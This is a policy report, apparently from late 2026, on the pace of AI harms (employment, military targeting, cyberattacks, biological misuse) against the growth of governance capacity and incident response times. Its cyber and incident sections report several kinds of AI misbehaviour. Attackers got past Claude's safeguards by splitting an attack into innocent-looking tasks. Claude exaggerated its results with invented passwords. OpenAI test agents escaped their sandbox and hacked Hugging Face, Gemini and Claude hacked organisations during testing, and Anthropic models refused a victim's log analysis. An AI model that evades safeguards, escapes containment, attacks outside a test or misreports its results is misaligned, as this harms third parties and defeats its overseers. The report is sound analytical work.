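The firms in Raymond and Dillon's study employ about 8,000 people on average, so 16 fewer hires a quarter is only 0.2 percent of their workforce. A change that keeps many beginners from being hired barely changes a firm's total headcount.

The effect also takes years to build up. Suppose a firm has 300 junior engineers, a third of them leave or are promoted each year, and it normally hires 100 replacements. If it cuts hiring by 40 percent, it will have about 266 junior engineers after one year, about 224 after three years, and eventually 180. Even if AI stopped improving today, employment would keep falling for years because of hiring decisions firms have already made.

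Young workers make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11 percent fall in those jobs therefore lowers total employment in the sample by about 0.6 percent at most. Over the same period, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

New jobs could offset some of the losses, but *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that they appear later. Part of the delay comes from new firms, which start small and together create many jobs only as successive groups of them enter the market. The main ADP sample excludes new firms, so it could capture job losses without counting the jobs those firms create.

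Most firms have also only just begun to use AI, which fits the case for slow diffusion. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, 3.7 percent of firms reported using it in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. The bureau changed the question in November 2025, so earlier and later figures are hard to compare. On the new question, the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months.

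A count of firms using AI gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. In Raymond and Dillon's sample of large companies, 62 percent had adopted Copilot by mid-2025. Neither the count nor this adoption rate shows how much work AI does at the firms that have it.

Existing welfare systems are poorly suited to a slow, scattered decline in hiring. Liu notes that social protection often starts only after someone formally loses a job. A 23-year-old who has never had a job may not qualify for unemployment insurance, and companies don't have to report jobs they decide not to advertise.

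### Confirmed and disputed military uses

Nothing comparable to the ADP data exists for military uses of AI. Armies disclose some uses because they are proud of them and hide others, so the public record consists of official statements, leaks and manufacturers' claims.

The best-documented military use of AI is finding targets. A senior technology official at US Central Command told Bloomberg in February 2024 that machine-learning software had helped identify targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria earlier that month. She said people checked the software's suggestions. In late 2023 the Israeli army described on its website a system called Habsora ("the Gospel"), which uses AI to recommend targets quickly.

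A second Israeli system, Lavender, is much more controversial. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that the software had flagged up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The magazine's sources and the army agree that the system exists but disagree about how much officers relied on it.

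In Ukraine, AI mostly helps drones finish an attack. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres before the target. With AI guidance, the pilot chooses a target and the drone keeps following it after the link fails. The drone-software company Auterion announced in 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract, which suggests the technology was past the experimental stage. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, has reported that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Nobody has published independent battlefield measurements that confirm this.

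Armies also use AI to support commanders, such as by combining satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map. NATO bought a version of Maven, an American system of this kind, in 2025, but the purchase does not show that the software has changed the outcome of a battle.

There is weaker evidence that weapons have chosen and attacked people with no human involvement. A panel of UN experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that the drones could attack without a data link to their operator. The panel didn't establish that the drones had attacked without that link, or that they had killed anyone.

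Military use of AI has clearly increased, but nobody can chart the harm it has done over time, because that would require knowing who would have died without it. Better accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less harm, since AI can also increase the number of attacks. If an army cuts its rate of wrongly chosen targets from 10 to 5 percent but picks 500 targets a month instead of 100, the number of wrong targets rises from 10 to 25 a month.

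### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026, but did not decide whether the agreement would be binding.

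The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. Russia and the United States have both opposed a binding treaty, and both are developing the weapons it would cover. Support elsewhere is broad. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks and three voted against, but General Assembly resolutions aren't binding.

Twelve years of talks have not produced a rule that any army has to follow, though Ukraine has already used AI-guided drones in large numbers. Even if countries agree on a new protocol to the convention at the Review Conference, it would take effect six months after the twentieth country accepts it, in May 2027 at the earliest, and would bind only the countries that join.

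### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures a model's cyber capability by how long the tasks it can complete by itself would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI's estimate had shortened to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

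Task length would grow 2.8-fold a year under the 8-month doubling estimate and almost 6-fold under the 4.7-month estimate.

AISI also tests models on simulated company networks that the attacker has already entered. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before. These results show what the models can do in tests, but in a real company, staff might notice the intruder halfway through and shut it out.

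The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company said it detected the campaign in mid-September and was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. They got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each attack.

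Several security researchers doubted that the campaign was as significant as Anthropic suggested. Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that would let other companies check its account or look for the same attackers. The attackers relied mainly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, so it had a commercial reason to make the threat sound impressive. It had to correct its initial claim that the attack made thousands of requests per second. China denied involvement.

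Some details count against the idea that Anthropic was advertising. Anthropic admitted that its own product had carried out the attacks, and that Claude had often exaggerated its results, for instance by inventing passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. It seems likely that the campaign happened and that AI did much of the routine work. The claim that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work is harder to accept, because Anthropic hasn't explained how it measured the AI's share. Bengio and colleagues' evidence of AI in real cyberattacks has a similar weakness, since it comes from AI companies' own analyses.

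AI capability in tests has grown much faster than recorded harm. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI took about three years to double, and nobody knows how much of the increase AI caused. Hackers may not yet have access to the best models, or may earn enough from old methods, and defenders also use AI. Attacks that AI agents carry out without anyone's permission concern loss of control rather than misuse.

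### Biological misuse

No one is publicly known to have used AI to carry out a biological attack with mass casualties, so all the evidence comes from experiments. The results differ depending on whether participants have to write a plan or carry it out.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet. AISI checked whether the procedures were feasible in a real laboratory. In its internal studies, novices with access to AI also succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks.

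Hong and colleagues directly tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in a randomised trial published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. About 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, which was the trial's primary outcome, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

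The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, and a trial this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, though chance could explain that difference too.

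The models in the trial are also out of date. Help Net Security cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have grown about twelvefold between August 2025 and November 2026. Help with laboratory work may have improved much less, because a model can't supply manual skill or notice contamination it hasn't been shown. But newer models might be better at working out what went wrong from a photograph, and no published trial has tested novices with them in the laboratory. Such trials take months to run and more months to publish, so their results will usually describe models that people no longer use.

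### Comparing the curves

| Risk | Harm so far | Trend | What the data can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic disruption | 19% employment gap for exposed workers aged 22–25 in the ADP sample | up from 15% in 11 months | how much of the gap AI caused |
| Military use | deaths in strikes that AI helped plan, number unknown | more armies confirm using it | who would have died without AI |
| Cyberattack | break-ins at a few organisations, by Anthropic's account | task length in tests doubling every 4.7 months or faster | AI's share of total losses |
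| Biological misuse | none publicly known | better written procedures, no clear gain in the laboratory | what 2026 models add |

Only the economic row contains a harm that researchers have measured repeatedly in the same way. The steepest curve, for cyberattacks, shows what models can do in tests. Comparing the employment gap with that curve would make economic disruption look slow and cyberattacks look explosive, partly because one counts jobs and the other measures ability. A fair comparison would set the cyber tests against tests of how well AI does office work, or the employment gap against money lost to AI-assisted crime.

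The first signs of economic, military and cyber harm from AI all appeared within a few years of one another. The United States and Israel had confirmed using AI to find targets by early 2024, when nobody had good evidence that young people were losing jobs to it. This doesn't fit well with the popular view that economic disruption will come first and military danger a decade or so later.

Economic, military and cyber harms began at about the same time, but the risks could still peak in different decades, and none has clearly started to decline. The order in which harms become visible depends partly on who keeps records. Economists can see a change in hiring within months because payroll companies count workers, while a military targeting error may stay secret for decades.

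The absence of rare catastrophes so far is even weaker evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a major AI-assisted biological attack had been 20 percent a year since ChatGPT came out, there would still have been about a 41 percent chance of no such attack in the first four years.

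## How fast governance capacity is growing

Governance capacity has no equivalent to the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI capability devised by the nonprofit research group METR. Its growth has to be estimated from budgets, staff, laws, inspectors' access and penalties. Most of these are growing, but much more slowly than the time horizon.

### METR's time horizon

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR first measured it by timing experts on software and research tasks, giving AI models the same tasks, and fitting a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed (Ziegler, Barnes and Chan, 2025). The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

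METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long it can work alone. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. When GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The people METR timed were new to each project, so someone who already knew the code would have finished sooner.

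METR (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), every 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold) and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold).

The faster figures are less certain. When METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This happened because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35 and 57 percent, while those for recent models rose, including a 55 percent rise for GPT-5. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The writer Dror Poleg gives a later METR fit of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, so those two figures have hardly changed since the expansion.

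Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always mean the same increase in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are little harder for AI models than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reached an hour in early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from models moving through this easier range.

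### Why the yardstick ran out

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Once a model can do nearly everything in the set, its time horizon depends on a handful of long tasks, and small changes move it a lot. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

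Longer tasks cost more to build and to time. Suppose an evaluator wants 30 tasks and pays three experts $100 an hour each to do every task. One-hour tasks would cost $9,000 in wages. Tasks that take a month, or about 160 hours, would cost $1.4 million and take at least a month to prepare. Evaluators therefore need much larger budgets to keep measuring as well as they did before.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR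 asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

The time horizon may greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares it with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

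OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. These gains sound more impressive than progress measured at an 80 percent success rate, but the two are compatible because 80 percent is a much stricter standard.

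A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stays the same size, real work lags behind the benchmark by 2.7 years at METR's long-run rate, or 1.2 years at the rate since 2024. Governments would have that much longer to prepare than the chart suggests. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would give them even more time.

Evidence also suggests that capability growth has sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that figure very uncertain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher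 spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not a major cause.

### Five years from proposal to powers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

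At METR's long-run rate, the time horizon doubled almost ten times between the proposal and those powers. The table shows the same comparison for some other rules, counting from the first published draft or bill.

| Rule | First draft | In force | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.6-fold |
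| EU postponement of high-risk duties | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 | 1.3 | 2.4-fold |
| California's law on advanced AI | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 1.8 | 3.6-fold |
| New York's law on advanced AI | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 3.4 | 11-fold |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | 9.8 | about 900-fold |

The last row makes the EU look slower than it was. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives 44 months and just under seven doublings. Developers also had to meet their duties for a year before the Commission could fine them, and several large companies had signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

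Laws also do not have to expand at the same rate as AI capability. A requirement to test every new model for dangerous abilities can apply equally to a model with a horizon of ten minutes or ten days, as long as someone still knows how to run the test. Comparing the two growth rates matters most for rules tied to a particular technical fact. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and this threshold will miss dangerous models if better algorithms let developers train them with fewer.

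A 900-fold longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean 900 times the danger. If danger grew in proportion to the horizon, it would increase 3.6-fold a year at the long-run rate, and no regulator's budget could keep up. But if each doubling of the horizon added one unit of danger, a risk of 10 units would grow by about 19 percent over the next year, which a determined government could match. The time horizon can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

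Rules written quickly can still leave gaps. China's regulator finished its AI rules in four months, but they apply mainly to services offered to the public, and much of their purpose is to control what chatbots say. They don't cover companies that use a model only for their own research, where loss of control might begin.

### Laws and talks still to take effect

The EU has also postponed some of the act's main duties. Companies that use AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring or credit decisions were due to comply in August 2026 and now have until December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. At the long-run rate, the time horizon would grow more than fivefold during the first delay, which lasts 16 months.

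*The closing window for AI governance*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, had predicted that the AI Act would be difficult to amend, but the postponement took only eight months. Although delaying a duty is easier than creating one, the EU can evidently change the act quickly when enough governments and companies want it to.

| Place | Law or body | Status in December 2026 |
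|---|---|---|
| European Union | powers over general-purpose models | in force since August 2026 |
| European Union | duties for high-risk uses | due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California | published safety plans and incident reports | in force since January 2026 |
| New York | safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | due in January 2027 |
| Illinois | audits | due in 2028 |
| United States | federal audit requirement | Congress still negotiating in November |
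| China | registration of public AI services | in force since 2023 |
| China | rules for AI that imitates human company | in force since July 2026 |
| United Nations | scientific panel | published a report in July 2026, advises only |
| United States and China | dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | agreed in September 2026 |

US state AI laws mostly require developers to disclose information. A developer covered by New York's law will have to report serious incidents, but no official has to approve a model before release. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome, and Congress could also override state laws. Federal policy otherwise relies mainly on voluntary agreements, including the White House accord of September 2026.

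The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve as individual experts. The panel's July 2026 report found that AI is developing faster than policymakers can follow and needs better safeguards, although it is "neither inherently good nor bad" (Moon, 2026, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*). Governments that distrust one another may accept evidence from such a panel more readily than evidence from a rival's laboratory. The panel can't inspect companies or require governments to act on its findings.

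As Axios reported in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, and regular meetings might eventually lead to limits. Neither government has accepted inspections. CFG points out that satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether the computers inside are training a harmless chatbot or a military system.

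### Staff and money

Britain has published the clearest figures. In April 2023, the government put £100 million into a new AI taskforce, which by the end of that year had become what is now the AI Security Institute. The institute has since grown to more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million for it. Spread over three years, that would be £40 million a year.

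The same budget paid for kinds of capacity Britain had lacked. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, puts total spending on AI security at more than £415 million, including £165 million for protection against biological threats and £70 million for a centre that tracks weaknesses in the country's computer systems.

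The American counterpart is much smaller. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The European Commission planned for 140 staff when it set up its AI Office in 2024 and reported more than 125 a year later. Only some of them can examine an advanced model, since the staff also includes lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI.

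These institutes' strengths can't be added together, because they belong to different governments. The British institute has the most technical expertise of the three but no legal power to demand a model or stop its release. The AI Office supports a regulator that can do both but has fewer specialists. The American centre is in the country where most of the leading companies are based, but it tests their models by agreement. A single government with all three advantages would be far better prepared than any of these governments is now.

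### Access to companies' evidence

Outside evaluators have gained better access to AI companies, though mostly on the companies' terms. Four METR researchers studied Anthropic by working there for 11 weeks, where they saw unreleased results and data on training. Few outsiders had ever had as much access. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

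Anthropic has also promised six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies still decide whether to grant such access, which leaves evaluators far less independent than bank examiners are expected to be. A bank can't choose its examiners or stop inviting them after a critical report.

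This helps explain why policy moves slowly. The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe arises partly because nobody has the evidence yet, but in this case the evidence existed and legislators couldn't see it. Bengio and colleagues also found that only a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn companies' voluntary safety practices into legal requirements. OpenAI wants governments to go further by requiring AI companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research. A regulator with those figures from every company could at least see whether the acceleration at Anthropic was typical.

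### What could speed up governance

A crisis can lead governments to spend more freely and settle disagreements faster, as happened with some earlier technologies. Britain announced its new AI security spending soon after models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security incidents during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Officials may have planned some of the spending before these events. CFG agrees with Wilkinson and colleagues that international cooperation may have to wait for a serious incident.

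Delegated rule-making, in which a legislature sets the goal and lets an agency update the details, doesn't require a crisis. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. Six months is also about how long the time horizon takes to double at METR's long-run rate. The AI Act took 63 months to become enforceable by the Commission, so a well-designed delegation can make later corrections about ten times faster.

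Regulators could also use AI. Britain plans to use it to search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and detect biological threats. An agency could use it to compare thousands of incident reports or check whether a company's safety plan matches its test results. By OpenAI's figures, agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involve writing code to run finished models. The monitoring result suggests that agents could help inspectors, though inspection may be harder because OpenAI's agents look for faults in runs the company wants to succeed, while an inspector may have to find what a company is trying to hide.

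AI would probably save only a modest amount of time. If drafting and analysis took up a quarter of the AI Act's 63 months and AI had made that part ten times faster, the whole process would still have taken about 49 months. Most of the rest goes to negotiation, consultation and giving companies time to comply. AI could help with these too, but the people involved would still have to agree. METR's finding that models design poor evaluations also suggests that, for some time yet, human experts will have to decide what to test.

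### What could hold it back

Competition between countries gives each of them a reason to delay regulating AI. A government that slows its own companies may fall behind a rival militarily or economically, and without inspections it can't know whether the rival has slowed down too. This pressure affects military AI most. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and CFG lists defence, disruption of the labour market and concentration of power among the problems largely outside the act.

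Companies can also lobby for delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. The Commission did propose a postponement, but its stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. The lobbying and the late standards probably both mattered, and late standards give lobbyists a much better argument. CFG adds that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions, which is serious for a country with few AI companies of its own.

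Governments also compete with AI companies for experts. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. Some people have moved the other way, including Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, who came from Google DeepMind. But governments pay much less, and they would now also struggle to match the amount of AI that company researchers use. OpenAI says its median researcher's use had reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Giving 100 government researchers as much would cost $60 million a year, more than Britain's extra £120 million would provide annually if it had to last three years.

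Companies could make up some of the difference. The British biosecurity programme will receive up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be the only affordable way for officials to use the best models, but it leaves them relying on companies whose products they also have to assess.

### What mature governance would look like

CFG thinks governments need more technical expertise, faster ways to change policy and better forecasting. These would help, but a government could have all three and still be unable to stop a dangerous release. A stricter test of maturity is whether governments can act fast enough to contain a new danger before it spreads. For misuse, they would have to do so within the adaptation buffer, which is roughly four months.

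For governance to be ready, independent evaluators would need a legal right to see a company's evidence about its unreleased models, and a regulator would need the power to stop work on those models within weeks. The regulator would also need to have used that power successfully at least once, because nobody knows whether a new power will hold up in court or against a company determined to resist it. For risks that cross borders, countries would need some way to check on one another.

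The legal dates for some of this mark when people must comply or officials may act, but the system may not be working by then. Earlier EU laws suggest how long enforcement takes. The Commission imposed its first fines under the Digital Markets Act about 13 months after large technology companies had to comply, and its first fine under the Digital Services Act about 27 months after that law's duties began. Counting from August 2026, the same delays would put the first fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models between September 2027 and November 2028. The record fine under the EU's privacy law came five years after the law took effect, and the same delay for the AI Act would run to 2031.

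| Part of governance capacity | Progress by December 2026 | Earliest date the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power over general-purpose models | the EU has it | 2026, in the EU |
| Tested enforcement of that power | too early for a record | late 2027 to 2028 |
| Mandatory independent audits | some state laws passed | 2028, in Illinois |
| Rules for high-risk uses | postponed | December 2027 to August 2028 |
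| Ability to stop a dangerous model within weeks | untested | none |
| International inspection | no agreement | none |
| Limits on military AI | voluntary principles and talks | none |
| Permanent support for displaced workers | mostly existing welfare systems | none |

At most, this evidence suggests that the EU and a few American states could have a working system for supervising AI companies around 2028, if nobody postpones it again. Between December 2026 and December 2028, the time horizon would grow about 13-fold at METR's long-run rate and almost 300-fold at the rate since 2024. Regulators will therefore have to use their new powers on systems quite different from the ones legislators had in mind.

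Any estimate of how long international inspection will take to establish would have to rely on earlier treaties, which took from 15 years to several decades. The US–China dialogue could lead to something faster, but the length of the talks can't be predicted from an agreement to hold them. For the same reason, there is no estimated date for governance of military AI. The main obstacle to helping displaced workers is political, and a rich country's government could act within a single budget if it wanted to.

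## Response times after AI incidents and attempts to slow development

AI systems broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026, which gives some evidence of how companies and governments respond to AI incidents. A response lag is the time between a harmful event and a given action, such as detecting the event, telling the people affected, investigating it or, if necessary, forcing a change. After these break-ins, some of these actions took a day and others took months.

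### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them on isolated computers with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI describes this as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. According to METR, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

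The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had established whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026). On 26 August OpenAI published its full account. Washenko (2026) welcomed its transparency in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published independent reports the same day as OpenAI's account. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry about two weeks later.

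OpenAI took a long time to notice the attack but admitted it soon after finding out. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Antena 3's *Politico*, a Romanian broadcaster's summary of Politico's reporting. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face, which would be about a day after OpenAI found out. Earlier warnings had given OpenAI about two months to realise that its test environment wasn't secure, since its agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July.

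AI safeguards hindered Hugging Face's investigation. James reports that Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. Safeguards meant to stop AI from helping hackers can also slow down the hackers' victims, unless AI companies arrange access for defenders in advance.

### Disclosures that took months

The Australian government took much longer to learn of an AI incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A Medicare portal was accessed on 18 June 2026. The government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September, and a parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. The government was therefore unaware of the incident for about three quarters of the 110 days between the access and the hearing.

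| Lag | Hugging Face breach | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9 days until OpenAI identified its own agents | part of the 84 days |
| Disclosure | 1 more day | the rest of the 84 days |
| Investigation | 37 days from identification to independent reports | unknown |
| Legislators' response | inquiry about 60 days after the attack | hearing 110 days after the access |
| Binding action | none reported after 144 days | none reported after 167 days |

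The last row covers the time up to 2 December 2026. By then neither breach had led to any publicly reported fine, binding order or new law, so those two lags could be much longer.

Google took about four months to disclose a similar incident. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Anthropic announced on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Anthropic may not have searched so thoroughly without OpenAI's example.

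OpenAI has also reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). No public dates show how long most of these organisations waited to be told.

New York's forthcoming 72-hour reporting rule would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI disclosed the incident within a day of finding out. The rule would help more when a company knows about an incident but doesn't disclose it. No deadline helps if the company hasn't noticed the incident, or if nobody can tell whose agents were involved. The research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website using tactics like those of OpenAI's agents, but it wasn't confident enough to attribute the attempt to OpenAI.

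### The attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry

The British government responded within days to a suspected AI-assisted attack in November, perhaps because it was the victim. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected the attack on the night of Thursday 26 November and took several online services down as a precaution. *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the department had confirmed by Saturday that the attack was deliberate. Benefit and pension payments continued, and the department found no evidence that anyone had obtained personal details.

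The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that a cyberattack on the British government was AI-enabled. Martin (2026) points out in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham's office was more cautious, saying only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. Neither explained what the AI had done. Human hackers with ordinary automated tools can also work quickly, so the attack is only tentative evidence of harm from AI.

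Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, an expert review of the department and a rapid check of cyber defences across government. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that he also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency next year. The government also wants to pass a cybersecurity bill, the only one of these measures that would place new legal duties on anyone outside government.

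Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at lower cost. Much of the defence against these attacks is therefore ordinary maintenance that organisations have put off for years.

The department would also have to support workers who lost their jobs to AI. An attack that stopped its payments during a wave of job losses would combine two risks that governments usually plan for separately.

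### A binding restriction within days

The US government had acted much faster in June, when it suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after the company published its safety assessment of them. Anthropic then withdrew both models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026).

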